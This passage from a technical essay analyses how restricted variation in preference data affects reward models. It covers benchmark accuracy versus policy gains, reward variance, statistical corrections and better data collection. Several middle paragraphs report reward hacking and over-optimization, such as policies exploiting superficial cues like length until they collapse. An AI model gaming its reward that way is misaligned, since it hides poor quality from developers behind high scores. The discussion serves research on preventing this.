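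However, restricting the range of the predictor doesn't change the slope of a straight line, and here the slope changes. Across the 12 matched models, the policy's score rises by 0.30 points for each additional benchmark point. Among the nine good ones, it falls by 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.02. The relationship levels off once a reward model is decent, and all nine policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues tried several training settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint, which may have evened out some differences. The same nine models' benchmark scores correlate at 0.71 with their best-of-16 results, although much of that correlation comes from the weakest of the nine.

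Using a reward model and a policy from different base models adds a problem unrelated to restriction of range. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score also did best in best-of-16 sampling. But it came from a different base model than the policy, and PPO with its scores raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5.

Frick and colleagues used human votes as the outcome. They chose nine popular reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench benchmark because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and they used each model's scores to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies and three unmodified models. Four of the nine policies did no better than the model they started from.

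Accuracy on PPE correlated at 0.77 with the outcome, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively. This comparison is unfair to RewardBench because Frick and colleagues chose the nine models by their RewardBench scores. On PPE, the nine models' accuracy ranged from 56.6 to 66.6 percent, the same range as all 14 reward models tested. With nine data points, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate.

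Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, avoided narrow selection by choosing 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They trained four policies with each reward model and used another, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. For all four policies, the correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. This is the best evidence that similarity among the reward models isn't the whole explanation for weak correlations, although 13 data points leave a wide margin of error.

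Lai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs and policy quality among seven reward models whose accuracy ranged only from 73 to 76 percent. The correlation is weak mostly because of one model, RRM-32B, which had average accuracy but produced a poor policy, rather than because of range restriction. Without RRM-32B, the published figures give a correlation of 0.81 over the same narrow range.

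These reward models write an explanation before choosing a response, and RRM-32B often chose correctly for the wrong reason. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, the better reply to someone upset about a failed presentation is the more empathetic one, but the reward model prefers it for its bullet points. On HelpSteer3, the language model Gemini 3 Pro judged that 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices had explanations that didn't match the reference, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B, which had nearly the same accuracy. When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if its explanation also matched, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.95.

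Reward models may also score well on benchmarks by relying on superficial cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found surface patterns in RewardBench 2 that correlate with the labels, but did not test whether reward models use them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues that benchmarks should test individual preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

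### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes response A with probability p and response B otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts the log-odds of A, and the average score rises with these log-odds at the rate

p(1 − p) × (score of A − score of B)

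If the scores differ by 0.2 instead of 2, the policy initially learns a tenth as fast, even though the ranking is equally correct. Learning is also slow if the policy almost always writes the same response, because the first factor, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.038 at p = 0.04.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this using reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses to the same prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. Training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores barely separate the responses the policy usually writes, and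 it can be fast with a much less accurate one. In best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may be one reason benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results so much better than PPO results.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs generated by the initial policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They again used ArmoRM in place of human judges. A sixth reward model ranked all responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were closer together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by the same number changes the variance but not how well the model separates responses.

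The sixth model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and the policy improved much more slowly with it. Across the six models, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy depends heavily on the sixth model, which the researchers had built to separate the two properties. Early in training, some of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself, which had a reward variance of 0.26, but their advantage disappeared with longer training.

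Range restriction can lower reward variance in two ways. If the policy's responses are all alike, any reward model will give them similar scores. If the training pairs hardly varied on a feature, a penalty on large weights can shrink that feature's weight. In the earlier example, only 20 percent of the weight remained, so the feature contributed only 4 percent as much variance to the scores. The policy then learns that feature more slowly than other features, even if the reward model correctly ranks responses that differ only on that feature.

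Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. In every case, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most, but because the model was inaccurate, true reward did not rise accordingly.

Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy is also a poor guide because some errors do no harm. In reinforcement learning, a response generally becomes more likely only if its score is above the policy's current average. A wrong score therefore usually has little effect if it is below this average or if the policy almost never writes the response. An error can even help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, the policy settled on it and stopped improving for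 a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave it −1, the policy went straight to the best response.

They used this to define an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

### Choosing the highest-scored response

Optimizing against a reward model also changes how well its scores predict quality. In best-of-n sampling, part of this change is ordinary range restriction. Suppose that among the responses to a prompt, scores and true quality are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.70. If a developer keeps only the highest-scored of n responses to each prompt, the chosen responses' scores vary less from prompt to prompt. This is direct selection on the predictor, so applying the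 Case II formula in reverse gives the remaining correlation.

| Responses per prompt | SD of chosen scores | Average score | Average quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.39 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and each additional point of score still corresponds to 0.70 points of quality. A developer who checked the scores against human ratings of the chosen responses could wrongly conclude that the reward model had become worse. The scores do increasingly overestimate quality, by an average of 0.75 points in the last row. But quality keeps improving as n increases, so the falling correlation is not itself a sign of harm.

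Response quality can fall as the reward model's score rises if the relationship between them isn't a straight line, for example because the very highest scores come mostly from the model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimization. Frick and colleagues tested for it by having reward models choose among up to 32 responses to questions with checkable answers. On average across five benchmarks, choosing from more responses generally helped. But on a set of programming tasks, many reward models chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew.

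Besides extreme scores, another possible reason is a negative slope between score and correctness. One of these reward models preferred the correct program in only 44 percent of pairs with one correct and one incorrect program. Using such a model to choose between just two candidates can do harm.

### Training the policy beyond the data

Best-of-n sampling chooses among responses the policy already writes, although a large n can reach very unusual ones. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, which can over time produce responses that were practically absent from the preference data. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and its scores can be badly wrong if the true relationship is curved, as in the earlier example with length.

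In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. As they optimized harder against the trained models, the scores those models gave kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider a reward that correlates with true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, such as the policy before training. They define this reward as hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove that its method of correcting a reward prevents this outcome.

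A short calculation shows how far such a correlation can be trusted. Let S be the score and Q the true quality, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's responses. If they correlate at ρ, then

S = ρ × Q + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E is an error with a standard deviation of 1 that is uncorrelated with Q on those responses. Training can make responses with a high E more common. How much depends on D, the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the old policy's responses. The new policy's average E can't exceed √D, so

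average Q ≥ [average S − √((1 − ρ²) × D)] / ρ

For best-of-n sampling, D equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With ρ = 0.70, normally distributed scores and n = 4, the bound guarantees an improvement in quality of at least 0.31 standard deviations. With n = 16, the lower limit is −0.23, so the correlation no longer rules out a loss. The gain of 1.24 shown for n = 16 in the table above depends on the assumption that the relationship stays linear up to the highest scores. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-16 sampling does, in which case a correlation measured before training guarantees very little.

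In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model's accuracy on responses like those in its training data was of little use for predicting over-optimization. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was right on 76 percent of UltraFeedback pairs but only 59 percent of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses was right on 63 percent of UltraFeedback pairs and 66 percent of the policy's. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses were poor for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimization.

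Lai and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter policy, one with RRM-32B as the reward model and the other with Qwen3-14B. The reward models' accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B eventually collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, programming and general ability. Lai and colleagues think the policy that collapsed had learned to exploit superficial cues that RRM-32B rewarded.

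Length is a common cue of this kind. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length was much more stable, and the policy scored higher on a chat benchmark that adjusts for style.

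## Which statistical corrections can be applied to preference data

No published study appears to have applied Thorndike's or Lawley's formulas to a reward model, so we can only infer how well they would work from their assumptions and from what developers can measure. Researchers have tested two newer methods on reward models. One learns from sparse user feedback, and the other changes how much each preference pair counts in training.

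Researchers in related fields recognize range restriction but don't always correct for it. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), students took an AI-based oral exam about programs they had submitted, and the programs' scores on automated tests clustered near the maximum. The researchers expected this to lower every correlation with the test scores, but made no correction because they couldn't tell from their data how scores would vary in a broader population. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) shows that correlations between automatic audio quality scores and human ratings change considerably when calculated within only a half or a quarter of the quality range, and proposes a different measure of agreement.

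Developers of reward models have an advantage over employers here because they can generate as many responses as they need, score them all and measure many of their features. Like employers, they lack outcomes for most cases, since people judge only a few of the responses.

### Correlations between scores and ratings

Case II fits a common situation. Suppose a developer asks people to rate only the responses with reward scores in about the top quarter. If scores are normally distributed, this halves their standard deviation, so u is 0.5. If scores and ratings correlate at 0.30 among these responses, the estimate for all responses is

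2 × 0.30 / √(1 + 0.09 × 3) = 0.53

The developer can calculate u directly because the reward model has also scored the unrated responses. Carretta and Ree recommend applying the same formula to both ends of the confidence interval. With 200 rated responses, an interval from 0.17 to 0.42 becomes one from 0.32 to 0.68.

Case III applies if software selected the responses using another score, such as a safety classifier's. The developer then only has to keep that score for all responses.

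Selection can also depend on the human ratings, much as in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017), which simulates a graduate school that admits everyone and later identifies the most successful students. In that case, the developer can use the Case II formula with ratings and scores swapped. But the developer must then know the spread of ratings in the target population, which requires collecting new ratings of unselected responses.

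Case II doesn't correct a reward model's weights, because it takes the slope as given. Correcting the correlation to 0.53 therefore leaves the model's scores unchanged.

The formula is also less accurate for pairwise choices than for graded ratings. Case II assumes that the outcome varies more when the predictor does, but if each choice is coded as 0 or 1 and the responses appear in random order, the standard deviation of the choices is about 0.5 however much the responses differ. Suppose a reward model has exactly the right scores, and its score differences have a standard deviation of 1 in the sample and 2 in the target population. The score differences correlate with choices at 0.41 in the sample and 0.61 in the population, but Case II corrects the sample value to 0.67.

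Cases I and V are useless for pairwise choices because both rely on a change in the outcome's standard deviation, which doesn't occur with such choices. Without that change, Case I leaves the correlation as it is, and Case V reduces to r × u(X), which in this example would lower the correlation from 0.41 to 0.21. Graded ratings do vary less in a restricted sample, but measuring the difference requires ratings of unselected responses, and a developer who had those could calculate the correlation from them directly.

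Curved relationships can make Case II less accurate than no correction. In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman simulated selection on six sets of variables from 913 schoolchildren. Every set had a curved relationship or uneven scatter, and selection depended partly or entirely on a second variable. The corrected correlations were off by no more than 14 percent when 90 percent of the children remained, but by as much as 37 percent when 70 percent remained. The corrected value was still consistently closer to the truth than the uncorrected one in five of the sets, but the uncorrected value was almost always closer in the sixth. In that set, the outcome rose more steeply and scattered less at high scores, so the selected children did not represent the rest well.

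A developer who has ratings only for responses with ordinary scores could make a similar error. If quality stops rising at very high scores, the slope is steeper in the sample than in the target population, so the corrected correlation is too high.

### Measurement error

Case IV requires the reliabilities of scores and ratings, and estimates of reliability can be very imprecise. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language model judges with human workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. When the researchers split the raters for each occupation into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at only 0.05. This implies a reliability of about 0.09 for the full averages, so even a judge that measured the underlying values perfectly would correlate with them at about 0.30, the square root of the reliability. Correcting for this error would more than triple an observed correlation.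 The reported interval for the half-sample correlation is 0.010 to 0.087, which gives a maximum between 0.14 and 0.40 and a correction factor between 2.5 and 7.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) studies the same correction for measurements from trained models. It proves that the usual correction has infinite mean squared error under fairly general conditions, because it divides by the square root of an estimated reliability, which can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In a demonstration with two measures calculated for the training images in each of 100 categories, the corrected correlation fell outside the range −1 to 1 in 70 categories. With all 50,000 images together, a more cautious procedure corrected a correlation of 0.64 to a plausible 0.88.

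Case IV's assumption about selection is also implausible here, because it would require that annotators, prompts or responses were selected for the dataset only by whatever the reward score measures.

### Lawley's correction

Lawley's correction requires the covariances of the selection variables in the target population. Employers rarely know these, but developers can estimate them from unlabelled text. To do so, they sample several responses per prompt from the policy, measure the features, and calculate the variances and covariances of the differences between responses to the same prompt.

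The method can correct a weight if selection depended on something the regression leaves out. In the earlier example, the developer kept the responses with the highest sum of truthfulness and clarity, and a reward model that couldn't detect clarity learned a weight on truthfulness of 0.16 instead of 0.3. In units of reward, truthfulness and preference have a covariance of 0.11 in the sample, and the variance of truthfulness is 0.68. If the developer recorded the sum for every response, including the discarded ones, Lawley's formula can add back the 0.19 of covariance and 0.32 of variance that selection removed. The corrected weight is (0.11 + 0.19) / (0.68 + 0.32), or 0.30.

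If the regression includes all the selection variables, the correction leaves the weights unchanged. Carretta and Ree give an example in which correction raises the weight of a reasoning test from 0.31 to 0.37, even though employers had selected only on the two tests in the regression. This can't happen under Lawley's assumptions, because the method applies the sample's values of these weights to the population.

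Lawley's correction treats choices as a linear function of feature differences, which is reasonable only if the differences in reward are small. It also requires a list of measured features. Length is easy to count, but having a language model rate truthfulness introduces measurement error. The correction produces adjusted weights for those features, not a corrected neural network. It is therefore better suited to checking what a dataset implies about a few named features than to training a reward model.

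### Importance weighting

Importance weighting changes how much each pair counts in the training loss. The weight of a pair is

weight = share of such pairs in the target population / share in the sample

Suppose 10 percent of 10,000 pairs contain long responses, compared with 50 percent in the target population. Each long pair receives a weight of 5 and each short pair a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The weighted sample has the right composition, but 1,000 pairs now determine half of the result. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size:

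(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 10,000² / 27,778 = 3,600

The developer's 10,000 labels give about the same precision as 3,600 would. If only 1 percent of the pairs were long, the effective sample size would be about 400.

Weighting has no benefit if the model is correctly specified, since Ge and colleagues showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is already close to optimal in that case. It helps when the model is too simple. The earlier example used a single weight on length for both summaries and stories, and a dataset of 90 percent summaries gave a weight of about −0.5. Weighting the two tasks equally gives about −0.1, which is the best compromise for a population with equal numbers of each, though still wrong for both.

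Weighting may also have little effect on a large neural network, because a network that can fit every training label can, given enough training, do so however the examples are weighted. The weighting matters more if the developer trains for only one pass through the data or uses a strong regularization penalty.

For ordinary text, nobody knows how common each kind of response is. A developer can estimate how much more common a response is under the policy than in the labelled data by training a classifier to distinguish labelled responses from new policy responses, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a response an 80 percent probability of coming from the policy, that response's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, a few weights will be enormous and many will be near zero, which is a sign that the labelled data hardly cover the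 policy's responses.

Weighting a test set is simpler because it doesn't require retraining. If a reward model is right on 60 percent of long pairs and 75 percent of short ones, its accuracy is 73.5 percent when a tenth of the pairs are long and 67.5 percent when half are.

### Missing labels

Another approach treats unlabelled responses as cases with missing outcomes. In multiple imputation, a researcher fits a model to the labelled cases and uses it to draw plausible labels for the others. The researcher repeats this to produce several complete datasets, analyses each one, and averages the results.

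In *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) compared Thorndike's formulas with imputation based on logistic regression for outcomes with only two values, such as whether a student graduates. They simulated 5,000 datasets of 500 applicants for each of four conditions and selected between 10 and 90 percent of the applicants. When selection was on the predictor and the outcome was naturally two-valued, the mean squared error of Thorndike's Case II formula was 2 to 10 times as large as that of imputation. With 10 percent selected, however, imputation underestimated the correlation by 0.09 on average and Case II by 0.05. Pfaffel and colleagues urge caution when more than 70 percent of outcomes are missing. For a reward model, nearly all outcomes are missing, because annotators compare only a tiny share of the responses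 that a policy can generate.

Imputation can estimate how closely reward scores would follow people's choices in a wider set of responses. It can't improve the reward model's weights if it uses the same Bradley–Terry model, because the imputed choices then follow the weights learned from the labelled pairs, and retraining on them returns the same weights. Imputation can help if it also uses recorded information that the reward model lacks, such as a quality filter's score.

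A simpler method is to mark the response with the higher reward as preferred in every unlabelled pair, but this makes the completed data fit the model too well. Pfaffel and colleagues likewise warn against filling in a single predicted value, because it makes correlations too high.

These methods fail if selection depends on something unrecorded, such as how satisfied users are when they decide whether to give feedback. The economist James Heckman published a model for such cases in 1979. It consists of an equation for whether a case enters the sample and another for its outcome, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two to correlate. If both parts have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at ρ, the average unexplained part of the outcome among the selected cases is

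ρ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability of selection and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Including φ(z)/Φ(z) as an additional predictor removes the bias.

The model is reliable only with a variable that influences selection but not the outcome. A developer could create one by asking a random half of users for a rating. Suppose ρ is −0.5, so that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, and that 2 percent of users give a rating unprompted and 20 percent do when asked. Average satisfaction among raters is then 1.21 standard deviations below the average for all users in the group that wasn't asked, and 0.70 below it in the group that was. Because the request was assigned at random, the developer can use the difference between the groups to estimate how strongly satisfaction affects who responds. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the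 assumption that the unexplained parts are normally distributed.

Heckman's original model is for continuous outcomes, so likes and dislikes need a version for binary outcomes. Heckman's method is more relevant to user feedback than to paid comparisons, because paid annotators usually have to judge every pair they receive.

### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents ImplicitRM, which models selection in user feedback such as copying a response. A user copies a response only if they are satisfied with it and inclined to act, so a user who doesn't copy it may be dissatisfied, or satisfied but passive. The method trains one small network to predict satisfaction and another to predict the inclination to act, both on top of the same frozen language model. The satisfaction network becomes the reward model.

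Suppose the networks estimate a 60 percent chance that a user is satisfied with a response and a 20 percent chance that the user would act. If the user doesn't copy the response, the probability of satisfaction is

0.6 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.55

Training therefore treats the missing copy as 55 percent positive and 45 percent negative. If the chance of acting were 90 percent, the missing copy would be much stronger evidence of dissatisfaction, and the probability that it is positive would fall to 13 percent. The method alternates between calculating these probabilities and updating both networks.

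To test ImplicitRM, the researchers converted the explicit ratings in three public datasets into two categories. They then hid some of the positive labels to imitate missing feedback and measured how well each method recovered the original labels. R² is the share of the variance in the labels that a model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback counted as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
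| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting, a form of importance weighting, gives more weight to responses that were unlikely to receive feedback. It helped little here because it still counted missing feedback as negative. ImplicitRM also produced better policies. A language model judged that 93 percent of one policy's answers to harmful requests were safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84 percent when the reward model had counted missing feedback as negative.

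The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct. The data alone can't guarantee this, because they show only how often users copy each kind of response. A copying rate of 12 percent could mean that 60 percent of users were satisfied and each satisfied user had a 20 percent chance of copying the response, or that 30 percent were satisfied and each had a 40 percent chance. These two explanations give the response very different rewards. Asking randomly chosen users for feedback would help to distinguish them, as in Heckman's model.

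The simulation is also easier than real feedback. ImplicitRM is meant for situations in which users copy some kinds of responses more than others, regardless of satisfaction, but the simulated chance of acting depended on satisfaction and not on the kind of response. The researchers varied the share of satisfied users who gave feedback from 10 to 90 percent, whereas real users usually rate no more than a few percent of interactions. ImplicitRM improved most over the simplest method at the low end of the simulated range, so it is promising for sparse feedback, but it still needs a test on real users.

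### Pairs constructed from a larger set

Daniel McFadden showed in 1978 how to estimate a choice model from a sample of the alternatives that were available to people. If someone chose response j from a large set and the researcher keeps only a subset D, the model should replace the reward r(j) with

r(j) + log π(D | j)

where π(D | j) is the probability of drawing D if j was the person's choice.

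Most preference data don't need McFadden's correction, since the annotator compared exactly the responses in the pair. It matters when developers construct pairs afterward from logs. Suppose users chose among many drafts, and the developer pairs each chosen draft with a rejected one, favoring long rejected drafts. If a short draft won, a particular long draft has a 50 percent chance of becoming its partner. If the long draft won, the short one has only a 10 percent chance. If users like both equally, the short draft still wins 83 percent of the pairs between the two, and the reward model would learn to penalize length. The correction adds log 5, or 1.61, to the short draft's side during training, so that the sampling rule accounts for the extra wins instead of the learned reward. If the developer picks the rejected draft at random, the correction terms for the two drafts are equal and cancel.

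A developer can correct for a known filter on the labels in a similar way. If the developer kept only unanimous verdicts from three annotators with the same preferences, the training loss should use three times the difference in reward. This correction doesn't work if the annotators have different preferences. McFadden's correction also fails in that case, because it assumes a logistic model in which adding a response never changes the relative odds of the others. It also provides no information about responses that were never among the alternatives.

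### Reweighting by effect on the model

A developer can weight training pairs by how they affect the reward model instead of weighting them to match the target population. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses. They used 74,508 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset, to train a model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

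RM-Bench measures the bias by comparing correct and incorrect responses written in various styles. In the Easy pairs, the correct response is longer or more formatted; in the Normal pairs, both have the same style; and in the Hard pairs, the incorrect response is longer or more formatted. The original reward model was right on 88 percent of the Easy pairs but 42 percent of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

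The method uses susceptibilities, which measure how the loss on a set of test pairs would change if a training pair counted slightly more. To estimate them, the researchers sampled many small variations of the trained model and checked whether those that fit a training pair better also did better on the test pairs. They then calculated the smallest change in the training weights that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard pairs, and retrained the model with the new weights. About 5 percent of the pairs received negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

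A second version had separate goals for five types of task, such as mathematics and chat. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

| Test pairs | Original | One goal for all tasks | Separate goals by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

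The first version gained 14.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 14.0 on Easy ones. Accuracy fell slightly on Normal pairs, where style doesn't indicate the correct answer. The model relied less on style but didn't get better at recognizing correct answers. The researchers also used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although they consulted it when choosing their settings, and both versions were less accurate on it.

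The researchers also tried weights based only on length, but these overcorrected. Accuracy became higher on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell much further.

As a side effect, the first version lowered accuracy by 44 points on Easy pairs that test whether the model favors answering harmless requests over refusing them. The method had sharply reduced the weights of 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer had beaten a short refusal, and the researchers suspected that this caused the drop. Restoring these weights to 1 shrank the drop to 13 points without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

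Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but a developer can reuse the weights within a model family. The same weights raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model of similar size.

### Overlap and the wrong target

None of these methods works without overlap. If no training pair contrasts a religious response with a secular one, for example, any weight on religious content fits the choices equally well. Importance weighting would divide by the share of such pairs, which is zero, and Lawley's correction would divide by a variance of zero. Imputation would fill in choices from a model that has no information about this weight, and reweighting by susceptibilities would have no contrasting pairs to emphasize.

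Even with good overlap, a correction toward the wrong target population can distort the estimate. In an example from Carretta and Ree, correcting with a nationally representative standard deviation raises a correlation from 0.17 to 0.44, which implies a U of about 2.8. If the standard deviation among actual applicants were only 1.5 times that of the sample, the corrected correlation would be 0.25.

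A developer could make the same mistake by taking the spread of reward scores from a mixture of strong and weak models when the reward model will score only one strong policy. Suppose scores and ratings correlate at 0.30 in the sample. If the policy's scores vary 1.2 times as much as the sample's, the corrected correlation is 0.35. If the developer instead uses the mixture, whose scores vary three times as much as the sample's, the corrected correlation is 0.69.

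Whether the reweighted model in *Patterning in Practice* is an improvement also depends on the choice of target. If Easy and Hard pairs are equally common, the first version is about as accurate as the original. If 80 percent of the pairs are Easy, because better responses are usually longer, accuracy falls from 79 to 70 percent. But a policy trained to maximize the reward can learn to write long, poor responses, which makes Hard pairs more common. The right weights therefore depend on how far training will move the policy, and a developer may have to re-estimate them as the policy changes.

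The table gives a verdict on each method, assuming overlap and a suitable target population.

| Method | Do developers have what it needs? | What it can repair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case II | Usually, if selection was on the reward score | A correlation between scores and graded ratings | Usable for evaluation, but not for weights |
| Case III | Yes, if they kept the selection scores | The same, after selection on another score | Usable for evaluation |
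| Cases I and V | Only with ratings of unselected responses | Nothing for pairwise choices | Not useful |
| Case IV | Reliabilities are often uncertain | A correlation, under an implausible assumption | Not recommended |
| Lawley | Yes, for features they can measure | Correlations, and some weights on named features | Useful for checking a dataset |
| Importance weighting | Yes, from unlabelled policy responses | Test accuracy, and the average fit of a model that is too simple | Usable with moderate weights |
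| Multiple imputation | Yes, if selection depended on recorded variables | Estimates for unlabelled responses, rarely weights | Limited use |
| Heckman | Only with a variable that affects selection alone | Bias from users who choose whether to respond | Promising with randomized requests |
| McFadden | Yes, if they know how they drew the pairs | Bias in pairs constructed from logs | Use when the draw wasn't random |
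| ImplicitRM | Partly, since satisfaction and inclination to act are hard to separate | Missing positive feedback | Promising, but tested only on simulated feedback |
| Susceptibilities | Yes, with a suitable benchmark and enough computing power | Reliance on a feature that the benchmark varies | Effective, but prone to side effects |

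## Collecting preference data with wider variation

Statistical corrections can't replace comparisons that annotators never made, and most corrections also require information about the target population. Developers can obtain both the comparisons and the information if they design part of the dataset in advance instead of labelling whatever responses are at hand.

### An unfiltered random slice

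A developer can set aside part of the labelling budget for a random sample of comparisons. The developer draws prompts at random from those that users send, samples two responses to each from the current policy at its usual settings, and assigns each pair to a random person from the population the model should serve. The developer keeps hard prompts, similar responses, ties and people who disagree with the researchers. The Army Air Forces similarly admitted recruits to pilot training regardless of their test scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard for preference data.

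Some selection is unavoidable, because developers can't show annotators private or illegal material and people can decline to take part. Developers should record these cases, along with failed attention checks, instead of silently dropping the people who fail. For the rest of the dataset, it helps to record every filter's score and cutoff, the model and temperature used for each response, and each annotator's screening answers. These records need to include discarded material, because Case III and Lawley's correction compare selected cases with all cases.

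The developer can measure restriction by comparing a feature's spread in the slice with its spread in the other data, which gives the SD ratio. If feature differences are roughly normally distributed, 1,600 pairs are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 2 percent. This requires no labels if software can count the feature, as it can with length. With labels, the developer can also compare the feature's weight in the slice with its weight in the filtered data. The two weights should be the same, apart from sampling error, if the model is correctly specified and the annotators have the same preferences. A clear difference suggests an omitted feature, a curved relationship or annotators with unusual preferences.

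In an earlier example, filtering reduced the weight on truthfulness from 0.30 to 0.16. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs a standard error of about 0.14 / 2.8, or 0.05. If the feature differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the responses are otherwise similar, the number of pairs is

n = 1 / (0.25 × 0.05²) = 1,600

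Other differences between the responses make the choices more lopsided. If these differences add a standard deviation of 2 to the reward gap, the average of p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and the developer needs about 2,650 pairs.

The regular panel can label some of the same pairs to separate the effect of the annotators from that of the responses. In the earlier example, the screened panel gave informality a weight of 0.95, and people in general gave it 0.57. About 500 pairs that differ by one unit of informality, each labelled by both groups, would usually reveal a difference of this size.

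Random sampling is inefficient for studying rare features. In the earlier example, fewer than 8 percent of random pairs contrasted a religious answer with a secular one, so reaching a standard error of 0.05 would take about 21,000 pairs.

### Editing one feature at a time

Developers can edit a response to create a pair of versions that differ in a single feature. If 60 percent of people prefer the longer version, the weight on that amount of extra length is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. With one-unit edits and a small weight, 1,600 pairs give a standard error of 0.05, no matter how rare the feature is in ordinary responses. Edits can also cover several parts of the range, such as 100 to 300 words and 300 to 900 words, which would reveal any curve in the relationship between length and preference.

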